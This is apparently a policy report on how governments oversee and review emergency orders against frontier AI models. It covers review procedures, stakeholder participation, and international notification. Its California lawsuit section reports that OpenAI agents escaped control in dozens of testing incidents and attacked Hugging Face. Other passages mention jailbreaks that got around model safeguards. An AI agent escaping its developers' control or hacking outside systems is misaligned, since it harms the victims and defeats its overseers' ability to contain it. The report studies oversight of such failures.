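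The July text of the FRONTIER Act creates no such board. The Under Secretary for AI Security could order a special assessment of one of the largest developers and obtain the unredacted report. The Attorney General, and state attorneys general who opted in, could sue over violations of the reporting rules and gather evidence through the court. But neither route offers a quick way to question staff at a smaller developer, and the bill exempts assessment reports from federal public records law. Trahan's revised bill could still fix this.

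Section 705 of the Defense Production Act may give the government another source of subpoena power. It lets the president gather information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise," as Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) explain in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*. The Commerce Department used this power in 2024 to make developers report safety test results. But the act exists to support national defense, and it was then due to expire in September 2025. An investigator needs a power that Congress doesn't have to keep renewing.

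All these powers are directed at developers. Somebody also has to investigate the officials who issue emergency orders. An inspector general could do this, or Congress could assign it to an AI board and require the board to report on every emergency order, including those that officials have already withdrawn.

### California's suit against OpenAI

A state lawsuit may produce the fullest account yet of how OpenAI handled its escaped agents. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI at the end of that month. Bonta sued the company on November 16.

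California's complaint accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), published by the California Attorney General's Office, Attorney General Bonta alleges that the company knowingly tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27.

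California says it learned little more from OpenAI even with a subpoena. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the state's complaint, which says OpenAI supplied "just a smattering of publicly available information," along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with Attorney General Rob Bonta's office, and that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

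If the complaint is accurate, OpenAI gave far more information to the outside investigators it had invited than to the state. Unlike Bonta, those investigators could not punish the company. This contrast supports keeping the body that finds facts separate from the one that seeks penalties, as in aviation. It also shows that a subpoena may achieve little until a judge enforces it.

If the lawsuit survives early challenges, California will be able to investigate more forcefully by demanding internal messages and questioning employees under oath. It could learn what happened in the undisclosed incidents, whether staff noticed the agents escaping before the July attack, and who decided to continue testing. Other governments could use the evidence to judge whether the July attack was an isolated failure.

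Much of the record may still stay hidden, because a judge can seal trade secrets and security details, and the parties could settle before trial without publishing the evidence or admitting anything. The case could also take years. The legal question is whether OpenAI broke California law, so even a complete victory for the state would not establish how likely a future model is to escape. Because the defendants are OpenAI companies, the case may also reveal little about what federal officials knew or why they did or didn't act.

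The fines may matter less than the other remedies. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be only $400,000, but it could be much larger if the court counted every misled customer. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and wants court orders to change how the company operates.

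The July FRONTIER Act would probably not have blocked this case. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists state frontier-safety laws, including California's SB 53, as the laws the bill was meant to override. The bill does not override general laws that do not target AI developers, and Bonta is relying on such laws.

### Protecting people who speak up

Investigators need to know where to look, and employees often know before anyone else. The July FRONTIER Act would not stop a company from firing employees for reporting an incident to the government. SB 53 prohibits developers from retaliating against employees who manage the risk of serious safety incidents when they report a substantial danger to the authorities. An engineer with a different job who found the same problem might not be protected. SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal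 reporting channel.

Federal whistleblower law should cover all employees and contractors, forbid secrecy agreements that block reports to the government, and give people who lose their jobs for reporting a quick way to get them back. Companies can reasonably worry about leaks of model weights or working jailbreaks, so the law could protect disclosure of such material only through a secure government channel, while protecting wider disclosure of less sensitive facts.

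Officials who raise concerns also need protection. An NSA analyst who thought the agency had checked a jailbreak too hastily could not rely on the main federal whistleblower law, which does not cover the NSA. The analyst would have to use separate procedures for intelligence staff, which lead to an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees. Those committees would not automatically receive a copy of an order under Section 8. Adding them to the list of recipients would help them recognize a serious complaint.

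### Reviewing an order without delaying it

The main objection to such review is that it could delay the response when hours matter. The few specialists who understand a dangerous model would have to explain it to judges, legislators and investigators while trying to contain it. Officials who expected a lawsuit might wait for better evidence before acting. Each additional person who saw the evidence could leak a jailbreak, and a judge who misunderstood it could put a dangerous model back online.

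These are good reasons not to require a court's permission before every order, but weaker reasons to prevent review afterwards. US mining law offers a useful model. A federal inspector who finds an imminent danger to the public can order a surface mine to stop work immediately. The operator can then ask for temporary relief, and the Interior Department must respond within five days. Mining companies argued that this violated due process because the order came before any hearing. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1981, partly because review followed promptly.

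An AI emergency order could work similarly. It would take effect at once, and officials would send their written reasons to the court and Congress the next day. The developer or its cleared counsel would see the evidence by the third day, and a judge would hold a short hearing by the seventh. The order would remain in force throughout this review. If the judge found the evidence too weak, the government could have a day or two to appeal before the model returned to service.

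The first hearing would settle only whether to keep the model offline for a few more weeks. The government should have to prove more each time it asks for an extension, because officials will have had longer to run tests and users will have gone longer without the model.

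## Including users, smaller firms, states and civil society

At a court hearing on an emergency order, the judge would hear from the government and the developer. A hospital that had just lost access to the model might have no lawyer there, and the people the model could have harmed almost certainly would have none. In June, officials heard from Amazon and at least five other companies before acting against Anthropic. Nothing made public since suggests they asked a hospital, a small business or a state government what would happen when the models went offline.

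### Four arguments for wider participation

People outside the government and the largest developers have knowledge that officials need. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, radioactive caesium fell on hill farms in northwest England, and the British government restricted the movement and slaughter of sheep there. Officials expected the restrictions to last three weeks, but some lasted until 2012. The sociologist Brian Wynne found that scientists had wrongly assumed the caesium would behave as it does in clay soils, and had ignored what farmers knew about how sheep graze on open hills. The farmers could have advised officials on grazing, but probably not on soil chemistry. Similarly, a hospital can tell officials which of its systems depend on a model, but not whether a jailbreak works. This is a reason to ask users what harm a shutdown would do, preferably before an emergency, when they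 have less reason to exaggerate.

A few companies and officials may also share interests that the public does not. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that only a handful of companies were present when the White House presented its framework for reviewing new models. Smaller developers fear that customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models. Companies that work with open-weight models, which anyone can download, are unsure whether they could submit one for review. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, warns that an agency that keeps revising its own standards is open to influence from whoever has the most technical skill, and sees open public consultation as the main protection.

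However, the large companies don't always share the same interests. Amazon's warning led to the shutdown of a model from a company it had invested in, and Anthropic spent much of June arguing with the administration. The large companies are most likely to agree on costs that they can afford and newcomers can't. Khan describes audits and evaluations as a possible "tollbooth" for startups trying to build a frontier model. Outsiders have interests too. A startup that built its product on Fable wants Fable online, and an advocacy group may depend on a donor who owns shares in an AI company. Outsiders should disclose such ties, as independent advisers do.

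Another argument is that it is unfair for a government to take away something people rely on without giving them a chance to object, even if their objections don't change the result. Millions of users can't all speak, so someone has to represent them. People who have never used the model also have a claim, because a cyberattack could hit them, and they may not know that they are at risk. If officials heard only from users, they would hear mostly reasons to keep the model online. A consumer group or a state attorney general could speak for the potential victims.

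A small group's decisions are hard to correct because everyone who knows the reasons for them helped make them. In June, Lutnick took two weeks to readmit the foreign employees who might have helped fix the jailbreak. But large groups can also be slow to change a decision, especially one reached through a difficult compromise. The number of participants probably matters less than whether someone outside the group has enough information to notice a mistake and a right to a response when they raise it.

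State governments can act as an independent check on federal officials because some have their own laws and sources of information. California receives incident reports directly from developers. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) accepts that decisions about the pace of AI should not belong to "any one lab, company, or special interest group." Yet it asks Congress to override state frontier-safety laws, which would remove one of the few such checks. Khan adds that if Congress did so before federal testing methods were ready, neither level of government would have working rules.

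### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The administration has so far worked mainly with the largest companies. On September 29, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

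Stan (2026) reports in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the executives agreed on the text, but neither company signed. Amazon's missing signature is notable because its researchers found the jailbreak behind the June order. Zuckerberg had the idea while talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before, then circulated a draft, which Huang and administration officials helped shape. The accord's main author was therefore one of the companies it is supposed to restrain.

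The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including whether it hacks other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from all the others and makes sure that the company fixes problems

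These measures are sensible, but they all depend on the company itself. As Mascellino describes them, the reports go to the company's own board, with no duty to send them to the government or the public. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so a board committee would oversee someone who could replace its members. Internal checks also achieve little if managers ignore them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes that The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

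The accord has no penalties, no timetable and no enforcer. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing." The signatories seem to disagree about what comes next. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start," and the text mentions possible future laws. Trump's adviser David Sacks, however, presented the accord as proof that the companies were already taking responsibility. The promise could still have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it might be able to pursue a signatory that advertised these controls but didn't have them. But it would first have to discover that the controls were missing, and the accord gives it no right to see the audits.

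### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press story, lists its four leaders as national intelligence director Jay Clayton, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, adds that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent will take part. Trump did not say what powers the group would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

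The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15, which started a 120-day period, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. Counting from that day, the period ends on about February 12, 2027. The leaders commissioned the science council's report on AI risks and divided up some of the work. Clayton and the national cyber director will run a group on the accord, and Michael will build a system through which developers warn the government about hacks, jailbreaks and other incidents, according to Stan. The leaders told companies they would not tolerate late reports. No new laws or rules were discussed at the meeting.

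Trump promised that the task force would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure, as well as AI companies. That is a wider range than officials seem to have consulted in June. But his announcement set no dates for this outreach and did not require the task force to respond to comments. In early December the task force still had about ten weeks left, enough time to publish draft proposals, take comments for 30 days and spend a month revising them. It could also say which comments led to changes.

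The administration has reasons for working mainly with the companies. Vance said that it prefers working with them to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Trump has said he does not want to "stifle" the technology, and gave the task force the job of keeping the United States in the lead. The companies also have most of the technical knowledge, and a voluntary deal is quick. The accord took about a week from idea to signature, while the FRONTIER Act has been before Congress since July. These are good reasons for officials to talk to the companies first, but speed doesn't explain why they could not talk to hospitals or consumer groups in the following four months.

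In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the NSA, predicts that Clayton will let the six signatories form a self-regulatory organization. Clayton once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a self-regulatory organization for stockbrokers. Nguyen supports the idea but warns that nobody will trust six companies to define safety for themselves. He would add members from finance, health care, government laboratories and public interest groups. If the organization rejected their advice, these members could object publicly or take the matter to a government overseer.

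The right to an answer is the most useful part of this proposal, since six large companies could otherwise outvote everyone else. However, the stockbrokers' body has far more legal authority than the accord does. It can fine or expel its members, and the commission must approve most of its rules. Without a similar law, a company could leave an AI organization as soon as a standard became inconvenient.

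### Who gets early access to restricted models

Officials and developers have also been deciding who may use a restricted model first. On June 26, Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for more than 100 organizations, including large companies, financial institutions and federal agencies. Anthropic described them as US organizations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure," according to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026). GovCon Wire noted that the Commerce Department gave no selection criteria.

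An organization on the list could search its software for flaws before attackers had a similarly powerful tool, and it might also gain an advantage over competitors. The United States has roughly 6,000 hospitals, more than 4,000 banks and about 50,000 community water systems, so a list of this length had to leave out nearly all of them. Many of those left out are small and have few security staff, which makes them easier targets.

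Before the June order, Anthropic had given an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to about 200 organizations. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* reports that some of them kept access, and that this depended on the export rule rather than on who needed the model most. The EU's cybersecurity agency, for example, lost its invitation (Techzine).

A short list is defensible because officials could check 100 organizations in two weeks but not 50,000, and every additional user makes theft or misuse more likely. A large software company that repairs its own products also protects customers who never see the model. But while the criteria stay secret, a hospital that was turned down can't tell whether its security was too weak, nobody had considered it, or a competitor had better contacts.

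The government could publish the criteria, the number of places for each sector and a way to apply. It could also reserve places for information sharing and analysis centers, which hospitals, banks and local governments already use to exchange warnings about cyberattacks. One center could use the model to test software that thousands of its members rely on, so those members would not need their own access.

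### What a sudden shutdown does to users

An emergency order could probably do more harm than the June shutdown did. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so few organizations could have come to depend on it, and the order did not cover Anthropic's older models. An order against a model that people had used for a year would be much more disruptive.

A hospital might use a model to draft notes, sort patients' messages or check insurance claims. If the model goes offline, staff can do the work by hand, as long as the hospital still has enough of them and they remember how. A different model may be available within minutes, but the hospital would have to test it before trusting it with patients, because it may make different mistakes.

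In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Researchers monitoring the networks of 2,232 US hospitals found signs of disruption at 759 of them. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than two hours, but some customers took days to recover. The accident is only a rough guide to the risk of losing an AI model, because the crashed computers would not start at all, while a hospital that loses a model keeps its other systems. But it shows that many hospitals can depend on one supplier that most patients have never heard of.

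Banks are usually better prepared. Since January 2025, EU law has required them to plan how they would leave a supplier that supports a critical function, and US regulators give similar advice. A bank that uses a model to detect fraud may keep an older system running beside it. The plan may still fail if the backup product relies on the same model without the bank's knowledge, which can happen when a bank buys its software from a reseller.

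Small firms have the least protection. A software startup like Legion may have a single product and a single supplier. The JPMorgan Chase Institute studied about 600,000 small US businesses and found that the median one had enough cash to cover 27 days of normal spending if its income stopped. If that firm had lost all its income for the 19 days of the June shutdown, it would have used about 70% of its cash. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could last 45 days, long enough to bankrupt it. Most firms would not lose all their income, but with so little cash in reserve, a small firm needs to know the review date on the first day.

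Officials can reduce this harm if they know about it in advance. Under a narrow order, a hospital could perhaps keep using a model for medical notes while the developer blocked all requests about hacking. But the Secretary would have to know which hospitals used the model and how. Developers know their largest customers but often don't know what those customers use the model for. A survey of critical uses, updated once or twice a year, would provide much of that information.

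### Whom the public trusts

Surveys suggest that Americans do not want to leave control of AI to either the government or companies. In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 US adults, 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use it responsibly.

The wording of survey questions affects how much trust people report. When Pew asked 3,605 US adults in March 2025 whether they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, 44% said they did and 47% said they didn't. The question named the country, which people may view more warmly than its government.

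Gallup surveyed 3,128 US adults in April and May 2025 and found that 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if those rules slowed development. Asked who should test AI systems for safety, 72% chose independent experts, far more than chose the government or the companies.

All these surveys came before the June shutdown, and none asked who should decide to take a dangerous model offline. People who want independent experts to test AI may still want an elected official to make that decision. The results do suggest the public would be suspicious of an order that officials and a few companies had worked out among themselves.

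### Who should take part, and when

Most of these groups can contribute more before and after the decision than during it.

| Group | Preparation | Decision | Notice | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals, banks and utilities | List critical uses and test backups | One contact for each sector estimates the harm of a shutdown | Pass instructions to staff and report what is unclear | Give evidence of the actual harm |
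| Small firms that use models | Comment on time limits and compensation | No role | Get the scope and review date when large customers do | Report losses and propose a narrower order |
| Smaller and open-weight developers | Comment on thresholds and the cost of tests | Test their own models if officials ask | Check whether the weakness affects their models | Challenge standards that favor large rivals |
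| State governments | Share incident reports and emergency plans | Warn about effects on public services | Alert local agencies | Investigate and sue where state law allows |
| Civil society groups | Speak for free expression, privacy and potential victims | No role | Point out missing reasons | Publish their own assessments and question officials |

Small firms and advocacy groups would have no role in the emergency decision, because officials can't choose a few of them fairly in an afternoon. They would take part earlier, when officials write the rules, and again when a court or Congress reviews the order. This takes time and money, and large companies can send lawyers to every meeting. The government may have to pay small organizations' expenses, or the same few companies will dominate the consultation as well.

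### Delay, leaks, responsibility and collusion

The most obvious objection to consulting these groups is delay. In June, officials went from a phone call to an order in about a day, which left no time for public consultation. But calling a sector contact takes minutes if officials already have the number. US agencies also have a standard tool for acting first and consulting later. An interim final rule takes effect at once, while the agency collects comments and decides whether to change it. Officials could handle an emergency order the same way.

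Leaks are also a serious risk. Officials can keep the details of a jailbreak from most participants, since few need to know them. Advance word of the shutdown is harder to handle. A criminal who heard about it could rush to use the model while it was still online, and an investor could sell the developer's shares. Officials should therefore tell only a few people before the order takes effect and record whom they told.

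Wider participation could also make it less clear who is responsible for a decision. If 30 organizations help shape an order, the official who signs it may blame them for a mistake. As with expert advisers, the official should decide alone and keep a record of who said what. In June, the companies that called the White House influenced the decision without any public record, which made responsibility less clear than an open consultation would have.

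People worry most about collusion when competitors meet, because companies that discuss safety could agree to delay releases together or write standards that only they can afford to follow. OpenAI wants Congress to give developers legal certainty so they can share information about threats, tests and incidents. There is a good case for this, because the same jailbreak may work on several companies' models.

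Any protection from competition law should be narrow. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act already gives companies some protection when they cooperate for national defense, but officials have to attend their meetings and keep records. During the Covid-19 pandemic, US competition authorities also promised to answer companies' questions about joint projects within seven days. Developers could use similar arrangements, with users or consumer groups present whenever they discussed a standard rather than a secret weakness. Ferguson would be well placed to insist on this, because the commission he chairs enforces competition law.

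Only the risks of delay and leaks justify excluding most people during the first hours. Because competitors might collude, officials should speak to each of them separately in that time and treat them as witnesses. Concern about responsibility is a reason to limit who decides, but officials can still consult widely. Even on the first night, they could call one contact in each of the sectors most likely to suffer and ask what would stop working and how long it could safely stay off. They could alert state emergency offices when the order takes effect, publish the notice that evening and open a channel for comments the next morning, so that the judge at the first hearing would already have evidence from people who had lost access to the model.

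## Including other governments

A hospital in Manchester has even less influence over a US emergency order than one in Ohio. Its patients cannot vote out American officials. The US Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign citizens outside US territory have no rights under the Constitution, so the due-process argument that worked for Ralls would probably fail for them. British courts could not help much either, because states are normally immune from suits in other countries over their official acts.

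A government can also let a model that endangers people abroad keep running. Late in 2026 an attack hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) notes that the attack's speed and nature suggested the use of AI tools, though the investigation was continuing. If the attackers used a foreign model, British officials would need the model's developer or another government to provide the logs and shut it down. Britain could ban the model at home, but attackers could still use it from elsewhere.

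### How allies reacted in June

The June order made no exception for allies. Canada, France, Germany, Britain, Japan and Italy lost access despite intelligence-sharing agreements with Washington, according to The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026). The British government asked for an exemption over the following weekend. Washington reportedly answered that there was "zero chance" (The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*).

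G7 leaders met in Evian, France, that week. DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) reports that French President Emmanuel Macron refused to buy American models "if overnight, you can just flip the switch." Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi asked for "broad and inclusive" access. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney blamed overreliance on certain models and said, "It is never a good idea to have one option" (Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026)).

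Some complaints probably overstated the immediate harm. Bracy reports in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that Al Carns, a British member of Parliament, said British hospitals had been piloting the model. No pilot could have gotten far in three days.

Cybersecurity executives and experts made a stronger complaint in an open letter, warning that the order took the best models away from defenders while Chinese models were only months behind. Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). But defenders abroad kept some access because the order did not cover the earlier Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had shared with institutions in 15 countries, according to Al Jazeera's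 *US export ban on Anthropic's AI models further strains alliances* (2026).

The UK's AI Security Institute tested both models before release, according to a minister quoted in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a transcript of a House of Lords debate on June 16. One peer said the institute's testers had found ways around the safeguards, including some that might yield instructions for making dangerous substances. The minister did not address that claim. Nothing public shows that US officials asked for the institute's results before they acted.

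### Calls for national AI capacity

Many politicians concluded that their countries needed their own AI. Nolan reported that former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that others can unplug infrastructure they control. The order strengthened plans governments had already made. The European Commission had proposed its technological sovereignty package earlier in June, and Canada had published a similar strategy the week before. *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026) counts about 135 government-funded projects in 46 countries.

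These projects start from a weak position. Clemens Fuest, president of Germany's ifo Institute, said Europe has less than 5% of the world's AI infrastructure, compared with 75% for the United States and 15% for China. In the House of Lords, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute said the institute could train a British model for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars." A model trained on that budget might draft clinical notes well enough but would be unlikely to match Mythos at finding software flaws.

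*Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June 27, Sakana AI in Tokyo and 360 Security in Beijing had already launched models they presented as alternatives to Anthropic's. Leicht told Axios that Chinese open models would make an attractive backup for some uses, but he thought no country was close enough to the United States in data centers or chips to make the administration reconsider.

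National capacity would protect a country only from losing access. It would not stop an attacker who used someone else's model, and it would increase the number of governments whose mistakes could harm their neighbors.

### What the Snowden affair achieved

The US government has occasionally responded to the concerns of foreigners, who cannot vote in its elections. In 2013, Edward Snowden leaked files on US surveillance. President Obama reassured Americans that one program did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. American technology companies stood to lose foreign customers, and Cameron Kerry, then acting commerce secretary, describes pressing a White House focused on security to consider that damage. The administration later declassified many documents, and a 2014 directive gave foreigners some safeguards.

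The EU's highest court still struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States. In 2022 the US government created a review court for complaints from people in approved countries. They apply through their own governments and do not see the secret evidence. A similar body could hear allies' complaints about emergency orders. But the EU won that concession because it could block data transfers that American companies needed. Macron's threat not to buy is weaker while the best models are American.

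### The Manchester Compact and a possible convention

Britain will try to negotiate a broader agreement when it leads the G20 in 2027. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails: humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham also offered other countries the AI Security Institute's expertise.

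A parliamentary committee had suggested a treaty twelve days earlier. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists "international cooperation and a convention on AI safety" among five approaches that may be needed together. The committee has asked for evidence on how Britain could secure a treaty in 2027, but has not drafted one.

Burnham's guardrail on incidents would require developers to report them. None of the four guardrails would require a government to warn others about a danger or explain an order that cut them off. Negotiators could add those duties, but they would have to persuade the governments most likely to issue such orders. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China.

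A binding treaty would also take time. Britain signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in September 2024. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records a debate nearly two years later in which a peer was still asking when the government would ratify it. The convention does not require countries to apply it to activities that protect their national security, so a new treaty with the same exception would not cover an order like Lutnick's.

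The British government plans to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Most leading developers are American or Chinese, so a British law would have limited reach. But Britain will be asking other countries to accept duties it has not yet imposed on itself.

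### Channels for cross-border incidents

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) makes more practical proposals. Governments would agree on categories of incident and on what each report should contain. Each would name a national point of contact, set up secure channels for notification and response, and take part in joint exercises. Microsoft also wants countries to accept one another's tests where the methods are equivalent. This would save Microsoft money as a developer, but it would also keep scarce testers from repeating work.

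UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a September answer from the Foreign Office, says that the AI Security Institute already shares the latest information on frontier models' abilities and risks with its counterparts abroad. Britain also chairs a network of government testers whose members include the United States, the EU and France. The answer doesn't mention a duty to warn anyone within a set time.

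Police have a more formal arrangement in the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which about 80 countries, including the United States, have joined. Each member must keep a contact point open around the clock, which other members can use to request the preservation of computer records. Officials dealing with an escaped model could use this route to protect a foreign developer's logs, but only if they were investigating a crime. China and Russia are not parties. It is unclear whether the United States and China have a private line for warnings about dangerous models, and they might not announce one if they did.

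### China's four-phase system

China has a detailed domestic emergency system. Its Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases. Officials first try to prevent emergencies and prepare for them, then watch for signs of trouble and issue warnings, then respond to the emergency itself, and finally repair the damage. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* explains that the national emergency plan of February 2025 listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines issued that September apply the four phases to generative AI, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. They tell companies to prepare in advance, monitor continuously, act quickly and review their own response afterwards.

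Chinese law also lets officials step in before release. Developers of models that could influence public opinion must register them and pass a security assessment. The current rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security failures, not catastrophes. The tests and thresholds that the paper proposes would help fill this gap, but they belong to the first two phases and would be less useful to an official who must shut down a model that is already causing harm.

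The four severity levels could be a useful basis for agreement, since another government could understand "level one" without seeing the evidence. But the guidelines are instructions to companies that provide AI services, and they give foreign governments no point of contact. Early warning matters especially for Chinese models, because many have downloadable weights that Beijing could not recall.

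### What the health regulations would add

The International Health Regulations require 196 countries to report disease outbreaks that could cross borders. The previous version covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so China had no duty to report SARS when it appeared in 2002. The 2005 version covers any sufficiently serious event, including new kinds.

| Step | Duty in a health emergency | What could carry over to AI |
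|---|---|---|
| Assess | Judge an urgent event within 48 hours. Notify if at least two of these apply: it is serious, it is unusual, it may spread abroad, or it may lead to travel or trade restrictions | The short list of questions, which needs no exact probability of harm |
| Notify | Tell the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of the assessment | A short message naming the model, the kind of danger and any order |
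| Verify | Answer within 24 hours when the WHO asks about a report from another source | A duty to reply, with tests by a trusted foreign institute where possible |
| Share | The WHO informs other governments, at first in confidence | A general warning to all, with technical details for a few |
| Advise | The WHO recommends measures that are not binding | Joint advice from government testers |

Assessment and notification are the parts of the health rules that would be easiest to apply to AI. In June, US officials thought the danger was serious and were about to restrict trade, so under similar rules their own assessment would have required them to notify. It is harder to settle which government must notify, because a model can be available in many countries at once. The duty could fall on the developer's home country and on any country where the model causes harm. The health rules also let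 the WHO act on unofficial reports. A notification system for AI would need the same power, since Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, described it before OpenAI did.

Verification is much harder, because a developer will not send out its model's weights the way a country with an outbreak can send a virus sample to a foreign laboratory. Testers can often examine a model without its weights, as the AI Security Institute did with Fable 5 before its release. If the discovery is a weakness in a cipher, a foreign agency could encrypt its own message and ask the discoverer to decrypt it. Success would prove that the attack works without revealing the method. There is no similarly safe way to demonstrate that a recipe for a biological weapon works, so allies would largely have to take the government's word for it.

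Governments are also unlikely to share a discovery that they could use as a weapon. The treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents, adopted five months after the Chernobyl disaster, requires countries to report accidents at civilian reactors but lets them decide whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. An AI agreement might need a similar exception, but it should at least require a government to report that a danger exists when other countries could protect themselves without learning the secret.

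Another part of the health rules fits the June order well. If a country goes beyond WHO advice by turning away travelers or goods, or by delaying them for more than 24 hours, it must normally give its scientific reasons within 48 hours. An affected country can ask for consultations. The same deadline for AI would have required Lutnick to explain the order by the evening of Sunday, June 14.

Countries often ignore these duties, and the regulations carry no fines. Complying can also hurt a country. After South Africa reported the Omicron variant of Covid-19 on November 24, 2021, other countries began banning travelers from southern Africa within two days. If a government reported a dangerous model, customers might likewise abandon that country's whole AI industry. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, withdrew from the WHO in January 2026, so it may also resist a similar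 new body for AI. It already belongs to the network of government testers, which would be an easier place to start.

### Why one government might act alone

Speed is the most obvious reason for not including other governments, since no summit could have agreed on the June order within a day. Telling them would also have made leaks more likely, including leaks of whatever intelligence US officials had about China.

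In an emergency, only the US government could force Anthropic to act the same day. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concedes that most of the leading developers are beyond Britain's legal reach. If foreign governments could veto an order, American voters would find it harder to know whom to blame for a delay. Officials would also worry that an agreement would restrain American companies while China ignored it.

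The refusal to exempt allies also had some logic, since a jailbreak works equally well for a user in London. A US official called any exemption "completely illogical" in a New York Post story reposted as Awesome Capital's *Trump officials won't let G7 access Anthropic's most advanced AI models* (2026). A peer in the Lords debate defended the order as an urgent response to real security flaws, said it had "no sinister or hidden agenda", and pointed out that American companies had also lost access.

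These arguments justify letting one government decide, but they are weaker reasons for keeping allies uninformed or cutting off foreign institutions that officials could name. Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026), citing Reuters, describes the letter as reflecting a fear that intelligence services in countries like China and Russia would use the models. That fear gives little reason to exclude an allied government's cyber defenders.

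### Three narrower options in June

Notice would have been the easiest thing to give allied governments. Fable went offline about nine hours after officials first called Anthropic, which left plenty of time to call allied cyber agencies. When officials made that first call, it was 6 p.m. in London and 2 a.m. on Saturday in Tokyo, so contact points have to be open all night. With notice, allied governments could have warned organizations using the models and would have learned whether the order had an end date. A call would not have kept either model online or satisfied Macron, who objected to the power itself.

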